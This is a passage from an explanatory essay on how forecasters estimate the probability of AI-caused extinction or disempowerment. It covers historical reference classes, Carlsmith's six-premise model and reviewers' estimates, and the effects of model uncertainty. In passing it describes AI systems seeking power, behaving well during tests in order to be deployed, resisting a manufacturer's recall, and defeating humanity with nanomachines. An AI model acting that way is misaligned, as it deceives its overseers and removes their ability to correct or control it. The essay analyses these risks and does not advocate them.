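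**Technological accidents** cover the possibility that AI harms people because its makers got something wrong. Freitas-Groff looked at recalled cars, withdrawn drugs and contaminated meat, and found rates of serious defects from two in ten billion to 58.5%, with a weighted average of 2.3%. Those defects rarely kill many people. He also extrapolated from recorded AI incidents to estimate the chance of one that kills eight billion people. He got at most 0.1% over fifty years, but called the fit tenuous. Steinhardt left technological disasters out of his main data because they killed far fewer people than wars and plagues. Unlike a defective car, though, a sufficiently capable AI system might try to stop its manufacturer from recalling it.

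**Conquest** is a natural comparison for people who fear that AI will take control without necessarily killing everyone. The usual examples are the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which small expeditions overthrew large empires. Calculating a base rate would also require counting the expeditions that failed and the much larger number of powerful states that left their neighbours alone. The Spanish had local allies, and Steinhardt notes that disease killed more people in the Americas than war did.

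In Freitas-Groff's document, the closest thing to a base rate for control is the share of resources that governments and corporations hold. His figures range from 4.7% to 50%, with a weighted average of 20%. Like an AI system, a large organisation can do things that no individual can, but it consists of people and depends on them for labour, taxes or customers. An AI system that could do without people would have less reason to share resources with them.

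**Species displaced by a more capable one** are the reference class behind much of the alarm about AI. About half of all species of megafauna (the largest land animals), and 67% of genera (groups of related species), died out between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago, after humans reached their part of the world. Hunting and habitat destruction were probably the main causes in many places, though a changing climate contributed.

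The result depends on what counts as the new, more capable species. If only humans count, the extinction rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no other that had caused an extinction. Dividing the 50% by eight gives 6.25%, and dividing it by all 450 or so species of primate gives 0.11%. In support, he cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's observation that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never had control over the fate of mice.

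The choice of victims matters just as much. In Steinhardt's tables of mammals heavier than 10 kg, 34% of species disappeared. Losses were 79% among animals heavier than a tonne and 10% among those under 50 kg. Southern Africa lost 5% of its species and Australasia lost 67%. African animals had evolved alongside humans and had time to develop defences, while Australian animals met skilled hunters without warning. Africa is the better comparison if AI improves slowly enough for people to adapt to each new system, and Australia is better if a highly capable system arrives suddenly.

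A reader of the document suggested that other human species were a closer match than mammoths, since they competed with us for the same food and territory. Freitas-Groff estimated in reply that *Homo sapiens* might have caused the extinction of one of about 18 such species (5.6%), the Neanderthals. Others died out for different reasons, probably including climate change, or interbred with us. He thought the evidence was too unclear to include.

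The biggest difference is that people design AI systems and can refuse to release them, whereas mammoths had no say in what their hunters were like. This objection holds only to the extent that developers can control what they build, which is what the original disagreement about AI was about.

People also use such cases to predict how fast a catastrophe would unfold. *Things usually end slowly*, a forum post, argues that extinctions and collapses of civilisations have usually taken a very long time, so anyone who expects a sudden end needs strong evidence. The post acknowledges that its choice of reference class is the most likely mistake in the argument.

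### From extinct mammals to 5–60%

Freitas-Groff combined his reference classes to estimate two probabilities. Depending on the method, the probability that superhuman AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The probability that AGI controls current human resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He expected the probability of an existential catastrophe to lie between these two sets of estimates, because it includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction.

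Freitas-Groff's 5–60% range describes how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do, as he explained to a reader who asked about the loss of human autonomy. He derived it from several quite different quantities: the share of land that humans use, the share of assets that companies and governments hold, the share of work that machines could automate, and the chance that a big invention transforms society. The range is not the chance that AI takes over. If people decide what AI systems do, AI could control half of the world's resources without anyone losing their freedom. His rough guess was that AI would erode human autonomy over about 10% of the future.

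Before averaging, he adjusted for speed. Humans took thousands of years to drive mammoths to extinction, and he assumed that superhuman AI would act faster, so he used estimates of computing power to convert AI years into human years. He then gave the most weight to the species class, followed by the class of known threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological weapons. That second class yields a risk of only about 0.005% over fifty years.

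The choice of average matters more than either step. His weighted arithmetic mean for the probability of extinction over fifty years is 3.75%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.032%, about 116 times lower. Most of the 3.75% comes from the species class and its most frightening members.

Freitas-Groff's work is rough, as he says himself. For example, one of his published averages, for AI's share of the economy, is lower than the smallest estimate in the range beside it. There is better support for his more cautious conclusion that the reference classes give no reason to dismiss extinction as far-fetched, and that most of them don't support a probability above one half.

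### The same classes, different weights

Two people can agree on all the historical facts and still reach very different estimates of extinction risk. In this example, which uses invented numbers, both people accept the same three reference classes, each with its own extinction rate, and both assume that superhuman AI gets built. Each weight is a person's credence that a class is the right guide.

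| Class | Extinction rate | First person's weight | Adds | Second person's weight | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 30% | 60% | 18% | 2% | 0.6% |
| Threatening inventions | 1% | 30% | 0.3% | 48% | 0.48% |
| Known threats to human survival | 0.01% | 10% | 0.001% | 50% | 0.005% |
| **Total** | | | **18.3%** | | **1.1%** |

The first person's total is about 17 times the second's. Nearly all of the difference comes from the top row, and more research on the other two rates would hardly change it. If the second person raised her weight on the species class to 10%, taking the extra from known threats, her total would rise to about 3.5%. To justify that change, she would need to learn something about AI rather than mammoths, such as whether capable systems try to acquire resources without being told to.

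If both people take the geometric mean of the odds instead, the first gets 5.7% and the second 0.11%, a ratio of about 50. So the highest and lowest of the four possible answers differ by a factor of roughly 170, even though all four use the same three classes and the same three rates.

### Can any class justify a number?

Narayanan and Kapoor think existential risk from AI has no adequate reference class. They say a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic in three ways: with frequencies from past events, with a reliable theory of how the event would come about, or by asking people to trust her judgement. They think AI risk also lacks a theory comparable to the physics of asteroids, so forecasters can offer only their judgement. They don't think we can use forecasters' track records to decide whose judgement about extinction to trust.

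They accept that no event has a perfectly correct reference class and that fit is a matter of degree. A coin toss is the easiest case. For car insurance, choosing different past data might change the estimate by 20%. They consider political events such as Greece leaving the euro harder, and extinction from AI far harder still. They reject animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as comparisons because none bears on the two main uncertainties, which are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

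Astronomers can estimate how often very large asteroid impacts should occur, although nobody has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. There is no known relationship of this kind between small and large AI accidents.

Freitas-Groff's results support much of this. His range for extinction runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700, which is too wide for an insurer to price a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor are also right that his species class leaves out the hard question, which is whether a more capable species will exist at all. Cases like the mammoth's can only provide a rate for what happens once one does. A forecaster has to estimate the probability that one will exist separately and multiply the two, as the step-by-step models of AI risk do.

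Their argument is about public policy. They say that if two people announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would change the law without seeing the evidence. A government that restricts the release of open AI models burdens particular people and companies, so it owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't provide one.

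In October 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay because talk of p(doom) had become so influential. In a new preface, they deny that forecasters mean to mislead anyone and say that numerical forecasts are generally good. Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. He and Kapoor object to policymakers treating a probability of AI extinction as if it came from a tested method.

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the same two authors, likens AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as people worked out how to use them. They expect people to stay in control of AI and recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse. This is consistent with their criticism of p(doom), because they accept that past technologies can offer qualitative lessons and don't calculate a probability from electricity. But a government that followed their advice would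 be betting that AI is more like earlier technologies than like a new species. That government would be much closer to the second person in the invented example than to the first.

The usual reply is that everyone has to start from some default. Freitas-Groff suspects that people who refuse to use reference classes fall back on something like "unlikely, so perhaps 1%", which is a worse starting point because nobody can examine where it came from. Graves made much the same point about nuclear war.

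A government can act on a default probability of extinction from AI without ever estimating one. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $1 billion and cut the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth. If the US government values each of 340 million American lives at $10 million and rejects the rule as too expensive, it is acting as if the risk were below 3 in a million.

The reply works against anyone who thinks that declining to estimate is neutral, but it doesn't make the estimates any better. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that officials also have no idea whether the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, and that governments ignore the possibility of an alien invasion without calculating its probability. That comparison is a little unfair, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to build more capable AI, and no similar effort is making an alien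 invasion more likely. It is still reasonable to ask people who want a costly law for a better argument than a probability estimate.

### What counts as an "outside view"

The case for starting from reference classes comes from research on more ordinary predictions. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once helped write a school textbook that his team expected to finish in about two years. A colleague who knew of similar projects then recalled that about 40% were never finished and the rest took at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In a 1993 paper, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the story to contrast the "inside view", which works from the details of a plan, with the "outside view", which starts from the outcomes of similar plans. Freitas-Groff cites their conclusion that the outside view is much more likely to be realistic, and Tetlock's finding that the best forecasters usually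 begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

The textbook team had an easy choice of class. For AI, critics say, the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which one side cites mammoths and the other cites electricity. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, complained that people say "outside view" to end a conversation, as if any further argument about the details were a symptom of bias. Freitas-Groff agrees that this is a misuse. He recommends reference classes as a starting point, and his own final estimates were higher than the ones his classes produced.

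Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, thinks the term "outside view" is harmful. In a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*, he pointed out that people apply it to much more than reference classes, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting a suspected bias, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. The research behind the outside view's reputation supports some of these methods better than others, but the shared name lends credibility to all of them. He proposed that people drop the term and name the method they are using.

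His complaint applies to estimates of AI risk. "Taking the outside view" could mean deferring to the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey, whose median was 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment, or putting AI in a class with asteroids and biological weapons, which gives about 0.005% for extinction over fifty years. The events and dates differ, but not by enough to explain a factor of almost 2,000. MacAskill's version of the outside view combined a trend in technology with a prior against living at a decisive moment. Neither is a count of similar cases, so Kahneman's textbook project provides little support for using them.

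## Why do step-by-step models of AI risk give such different totals?

People who don't find historical comparisons helpful can instead list the steps that would lead to an AI catastrophe, give each one a probability, and multiply. This makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but it hasn't made their totals converge. When a dozen reviewers worked through the same argument, their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

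### Six premises

Suppose a young driver has an 8% chance of crashing this year, and one crash in four injures the driver. Her chance of being injured in a crash is 0.08 × 0.25, or 2%. The 25% is a conditional probability, because it applies only to drivers who have crashed.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the same method for one kind of catastrophe, where people lose control of AI systems and those systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The systems he has in mind make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Each probability below assumes that all the premises above it are true.

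| Premise | Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Such systems become possible and affordable to build by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than systems that will, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
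| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment is his estimate of the chance that AI takes over if misbehaving systems have already done as much damage as six Hurricane Katrinas, not of the overall chance that it takes over. He thinks the outlook would be dire by then, though governments and companies might still bring the systems under control.

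His 40% for alignment difficulty also combines opposing considerations. He expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems, and companies to worry about liability and public anger. But a system might behave well during tests in order to be deployed, and a company that is losing to a competitor might knowingly take the risk.

Small changes to the inputs change the total a lot. Raising the probability of every premise by ten percentage points, capped at 100%, gives a total of 12.7%, about eight times the 1.6% that results from lowering each by ten points. Few people could say whether their credence in a premise is 40% or 50%. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave about 1% and 40%, and he admits that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10% without publishing new values for the premises.

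The model also shows how much the total should rise if AI progress speeds up. Someone who is now certain that the relevant systems will be feasible by 2070 can raise the probability of that premise to 100%, which increases the total from 5.1% to 7.9%. If she is also certain that there will be strong incentives to build them, the total becomes 9.9%. Faster progress alone can therefore roughly double Carlsmith's estimate at most, as long as it leaves the probabilities of the other four premises unchanged.

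The early arrival of capable AI may well change the probabilities of the other premises. Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty allowed for up to fifty years of research, and he thinks a rapid rise in capabilities would leave less time to learn from early failures. If early arrival were certain and raised the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 60% each, the total would be about 18%. Someone who thinks capable systems have proved easy to control could lower the same two probabilities and get a total below 5%.

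### What separates the reviewers

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked people from several fields to review his draft, including academic philosophers such as Thorstad and David Wallace and forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the reviews and each person's probabilities. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their median estimates.

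| Percentages | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
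| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Superforecasters, 2023 | 80 | 90 | 58 | 25 | 5 | 40 | 1 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Smaller disagreements at several steps can multiply into a hundredfold gap in the total. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44% and Garfinkel's to 0.4%, a ratio of 108. They differ most on alignment difficulty, by a factor of five. They differ by a factor of about three on disempowerment, about two and a half on timelines, and less than two on each of the other three.

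Thorstad's total is so low for a different reason. His values for alignment difficulty and disempowerment alone would make it 32,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. He wanted a better argument that AI systems with many different goals would all seek power, and he doubted that people would lose power permanently.

Two people can also reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the risk at 2%. Wallace doubts that the relevant AI will arrive by 2070, but expects serious damage if it does arrive and is hard to align. The engineer expects it to arrive, but thinks people would respond to early warnings before it did a trillion dollars of damage. If both became certain that this AI would be feasible by 2070, Wallace's estimate would rise to 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

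The superforecasters gave higher values than Carlsmith for the first three premises in the table. Their medians imply a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to his 14%, but they put the chance that disempowerment would follow at 5%, while he puts it at 40%. They also thought it more likely than not that permanent disempowerment would not be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards that last premise as largely a question of ethics, which a good forecasting record doesn't settle. Aschenbrenner, who put the premise at 50%, thought that AI systems in power might have values only slightly different from ours, or even better ones.

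Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, used a three-premise version of the argument in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He gave the premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. Carlsmith had given them 65%, 35% and 20%, which also comes to about 5%. Most of the difference comes from the third premise, that deployed systems disempower humanity.

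Soares expects that an AI that thinks well enough could defeat everyone, for example by designing tiny machines that spread unnoticed and kill all humans at once. Carlsmith replied that such stories are harder to tell without nanotechnology, biotechnology and near-unlimited hacking. Soares thinks those abilities would easily be enough. Neither can show how much power an AI could gain by thinking, so even after a long exchange of comments, one person can still estimate 95% and another 20%.

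### Does a longer list lower the answer?

In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance of clearing each one would give Trump a 1 in 64 chance overall, and Silver's estimate was about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The hurdles weren't independent, because whatever got him over the first few was likely to get him over the rest.

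Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, quotes his explanation, which has three parts. People don't adjust their estimates enough when they assume earlier steps have happened. They overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so anyone who adds enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely.

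Harms was criticising an estimate by the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who put the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%. The blogger multiplied five probabilities to get this figure: a 90% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that people don't shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it could defeat humanity.

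Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and replied that he had explicitly conditioned each step on the ones before. Harms answers that saying so isn't enough. If ordinary training has failed, for example, the reasons it failed probably also make better methods less likely to work.

Some people who filled in Carlsmith's model noticed a similar problem. In the comments on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel said he was surprised that his values multiplied to only 0.4%, because he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. He and Carlsmith both accepted that the number of steps might have lowered the result. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, but his values imply 44%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, but they put the chance of all six premises being true at 1%. Using medians may explain part of this gap, because the product of the steps'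 medians needn't equal the median total.

Each direct estimate is between one and a half and five times the corresponding product. The multiple-stage fallacy would produce this gap, but so would the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge the story as a whole and forget how many things have to happen, so their direct estimates are too high. Bentham's Bulldog raises the conjunction fallacy in his own defence, and Carlsmith similarly warns that an argument with few premises can hide necessary steps.

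We can't tell which of the two kinds of estimate is better by comparing them. But even a correction by a factor of five would explain little of the gap between Kokotajlo's and Garfinkel's estimates, and almost none of the gap between Carlsmith's and Thorstad's.

### What has to go right

Carlsmith lists things that must go wrong before there is a catastrophe, while Soares, in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), lists about fifteen things that must go right if humanity is to survive. He puts the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. On Soares's list, someone has to find a safe way to use powerful AI, and a leading developer has to accept it and have time to carry it out. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones. The developer's team also has to stay together and keep its methods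 from leaking.

Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive, because every premise has to be true for catastrophe to follow, and Soares's is disjunctive, because any one of several failures is enough to cause it. The choice of structure makes a large difference to the total, even when nobody has strong views about the individual items. If survival required fifteen independent things to go right, each with an 80% chance, humanity would have a 3.5% chance of surviving. At 95% each, the chance would be 46%.

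The fallacy that Soares sees in Carlsmith's method can just as easily affect Soares's own. Harms gives an example in which surviving a century depends on surviving each of its hundred years. Someone who knows nothing about the year 2093 might put the chance of surviving it at a modest-sounding 99%, but doing so for every year implies a 63% chance of not surviving the century.

Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated and that the chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of their probabilities. A society that met one requirement would probably be good at meeting the others. If all fifteen were always met or missed together, an 80% chance of meeting each would mean an 80% chance of meeting them all. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity is generally incompetent, citing the American government's early response to Covid as evidence. His estimate therefore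 depends much more on that judgement than on the length of the list.

A commenter on Soares's essay noticed that the list also omits a premise he takes for granted, that an early AI system with the wrong goals would succeed in defeating humanity. This is close to what the superforecasters thought least likely. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, defended the assumption, arguing that human intelligence is far from the limit. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about three days of playing against itself. That is good evidence that machines can outthink people at Go, but much weaker evidence that a machine could win a contest against people who control the power supply.

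Carlsmith agrees that his six premises don't cover every route to catastrophe. A company might release a dangerous system by accident, even if deploying it didn't look attractive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He also leaves out disasters caused by deliberate misuse of AI, which Bentham's Bulldog puts at about 8% and considers more likely than those caused by misalignment.

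How much an added route to catastrophe raises the total risk depends on whether the routes tend to occur together. Suppose a model lists four ways that AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance. The chance of at least one is 18.5% if the four are independent, but only 5% if they would all happen in exactly the same circumstances. In the second case, adding more routes that depend on those circumstances would not raise the total.

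Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, thinks that AI risk is more conjunctive than disjunctive. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk* (2023), he points out that causing a large catastrophe and then killing everyone are two separate steps. He also felt social pressure to accept Soares's criticism of Carlsmith outright. He would rather give some weight to each framing, which seems sensible until someone shows that one is right.

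### When every input is uncertain

Carlsmith gave a single number for each premise, but he could easily have been wrong about any of them. Analysts often deal with such parameter uncertainty by sampling. A computer draws a value for each step from its plausible range, multiplies the values together, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible risks.

A simplified example shows why the distribution is lopsided. Suppose catastrophe requires five steps. For each step, there is an 80% chance that the true probability is 90% and a 20% chance that it is 5%, independently of the other steps.

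| Number of steps at 5% | Chance of this case | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 59% |
| One | 41% | 3.3% |
| Two or more | 26% | under 0.2% |

The average risk is 21%, but the median is 3.3%. A single unlikely step makes the whole chain unlikely, and with five steps there is a 67% chance that at least one is unlikely. So the world is probably fairly safe, but there is a substantial chance that it is extremely dangerous.

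Bates, a health economist, made this argument in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022). He surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. He adapted Carlsmith's steps to ask about catastrophe at any date, assuming that someone invents artificial general intelligence. The average answers ranged from 57% for disempowerment to 97% for incentives, and their product was 18.7%. He treated the numbers as a stopgap until MTAIR, a larger project to model AI risk, could provide better ones.

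After analysing the uncertainty in the inputs, Bates gave a best estimate of 1.6% and concluded that the risk was more likely than not below 3%. He argued that "means are misleading" when the inputs to a chain of conditional steps are so uncertain, and that people who worry about AI have systematically overestimated the danger. He didn't consider 1.6% negligible, and said he would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger if it carried that chance of killing him.

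The 1.6% is far below 18.7% because it is closer to a typical result than to the average. When the values for different steps are independent, the average of their products equals the product of their averages, so sampling from the survey's answers would leave the average at 18.7%. In the simplified example, multiplying together the 73% averages for the five steps likewise gives 21%.

Someone who can't tell which of several forecasters is right should use the mean of their estimates, and someone who can't tell which of these cases is true should do the same. The median of 3.3% would leave out most of the danger, because nearly all of it comes from the cases where every step is likely.

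Bates makes a stronger case when he advises funders to find out whether the world is safe or dangerous. In the example, research that established the true probability of one step would move the overall estimate to either 1.4% or 26%, a potential shift that can't be seen from the average alone. He thinks researchers should spend less time on when AI will arrive and more on questions such as whether alignment will be easy.

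His conclusion that the world is probably safe depends on how the steps are related, and he warns that it holds only under quite specific assumptions. Suppose that the five steps in the example share a common cause, such as the general competence that Soares doubts, so that either all have a 90% probability or all have a 5% probability. The risk is then 59% in four cases out of five and practically zero in the fifth. The average risk rises to 47%, which is now lower than the typical risk of 59%.

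The conclusion also depends on there being only one route to catastrophe. If there were five routes, each with a 20% chance of being very dangerous and an 80% chance of being nearly harmless, there would be a 67% chance that at least one was very dangerous. The same uncertainty about the inputs would then make a dangerous world more likely than a safe one.

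## What happens to an estimate when the model behind it may be wrong?

Bates's sampling allows for doubt about each number in Carlsmith's model, but it takes the six premises for granted. If the list omits an important step, or AI develops in a way that the premises don't describe, better numbers for each premise won't correct the estimate. Every risk estimate calculated from a model has this weakness, and allowing for it changes the smallest estimates most.

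### From a calculation to a credence

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look sound, many would have a hidden flaw, so a reader who also puts the probability at one in a billion is trusting the report far too much.

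Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound, and P(X | A) for the probability of X if A is true. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report provides only P(X | A). Readers have to estimate for themselves how likely the argument is to be sound, and how large the risk is if it isn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, and that the risk would then be 1 in 10,000:

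1. If the argument is sound, it contributes about one in a billion (0.000000001 × 0.999).
2. If it is flawed, it contributes one in ten million (0.0001 × 0.001).
3. The total is about one in ten million.

That is a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues assume a risk of 1 in 1,000 if the argument is flawed, which makes the total just over one in a million.

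The same formula applies to pessimistic arguments. Suppose an argument about AI implies a 95% risk if it is sound. A reader who thinks it is 50% likely to be sound, and who would otherwise put the risk at 2%, should estimate it at 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 48.5%.

A small chance of error matters much less when the calculated risk is moderate than when it is tiny. In an example from Ord and colleagues, an adjustment for possible error that doubles a risk of 0.001% raises a risk of 10% only to 10.001%.

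### How arguments fail

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The true rate of serious flaws is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues allow, however, that physicists may make fewer mistakes than medical researchers.

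"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible flaws in a risk estimate into flaws of theory, model and calculation. To estimate the chance that an asteroid hits Earth, for example, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model of which bodies matter and where they are, and a calculation of their paths. The usual division between parameter and model uncertainty has no obvious place for an arithmetic error.

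Calculations go wrong surprisingly often. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Programmers took nine years to notice a bug in a widely used search routine because it appeared only with very long lists.

Models can leave out something important even when the theory is right. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had neglected reactions involving lithium-7. They made this mistake even though they were excellent scientists, working in a hard science on something they knew was dangerous.

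Theories can fail too. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was producing more heat.

An argument is sound only if its theory, model and calculation are all good enough for the purpose. If the theory has a 99.9% chance of being adequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 99% chance, the argument has about a 98% chance of being sound. That leaves about a 2% chance of a flaw, which is far larger than a risk of one in a billion.

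### Strange matter and black holes

Particle colliders are a good test because physicists have calculated extremely small risks for them. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

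That analysis needed about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The safety case did have a flaw that the experts missed. Five years after the collider started, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that it ignored the survivorship problem. After correcting for this, they put the risk from colliders below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the earlier limit.

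The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), built by the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, raised a similar worry about black holes. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered it with three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed:

- Several theories predict that any black holes the collider makes would decay almost at once.
- Cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes on Earth. The collider's could be dangerous while those were harmless only if stable black holes quickly lost their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't do.
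- Even stable, uncharged black holes would either grow too slowly to matter within the Earth's lifetime or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But if all three relied on the same assumption, and it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be at least 1 in 1,000.

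Ord and colleagues then asked how low the remaining risk must be to be acceptable. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, the total risk must be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it "overly bold" to assume the chance was that low without further argument, and wanted more analysis before CERN relied on the safety report.

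Their demand for an argument is reasonable, but 0.15% is a less bold estimate than they suggest. Most flaws in a safety argument would not make the world any less safe, and the flaw in the RHIC argument apparently didn't. Only a mistake in the underlying physics would make the disaster much more likely. CERN has since run the collider for years without a disaster, which Ord and colleagues would also have expected.

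Some estimates in the debate were much smaller still. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford, and argues that such figures lack robustness. Even if his argument had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and a flaw implied only a one-in-a-billion risk, the total risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is negligible but 22 orders of magnitude above 10⁻⁴⁰.

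### The fallback figure

The risk if the argument is flawed, P(X | not A), can be called the fallback figure because a person falls back on it when she stops relying on the argument. It affects small and large estimates very differently. The table shows the two worked examples with only this figure changed.

| Fallback figure | Total for the one-in-a-billion report (1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw) | Total for the 95% argument (1 in 2 chance of a flaw) |
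|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 47.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 47.5% |
| 2% | 1 in 50,000 | 48.5% |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 72.5% |

For the reassuring report, the total is almost proportional to the fallback figure, and the original estimate of one in a billion hardly matters. For the pessimistic argument, how far the reader trusts it matters much more. With a fallback figure of 2%, cutting her trust from 50% to 10% reduces the total from 48.5% to 11.3%.

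The fallback figure has to come from outside the failed argument. A person might use the natural extinction risk of roughly 0.01% a century, Ord's prior of 1 in 4,000 from counting centuries, or a reference class such as species displaced by a more capable one. She has to defend that choice against the usual objections to priors and reference classes.

People's estimates move closer together if they share a fallback figure, the risk they would assume if their model were wrong. Suppose one person's model implies a 95% risk from AI, another's implies one in a million, and each has 50% trust in their own model. If both fall back on 2%, their credences are 48.5% and 1%, which differ by a factor of about 48, compared with 950,000 for the models. But if the second person falls back on 0.01% while the first keeps 2%, her credence is only 0.005%, and the gap grows to a factor of almost 10,000. Two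 people who both admit that their models may be wrong can still disagree widely because they have different ideas of what to expect without a model.

### Does more doubt mean more danger?

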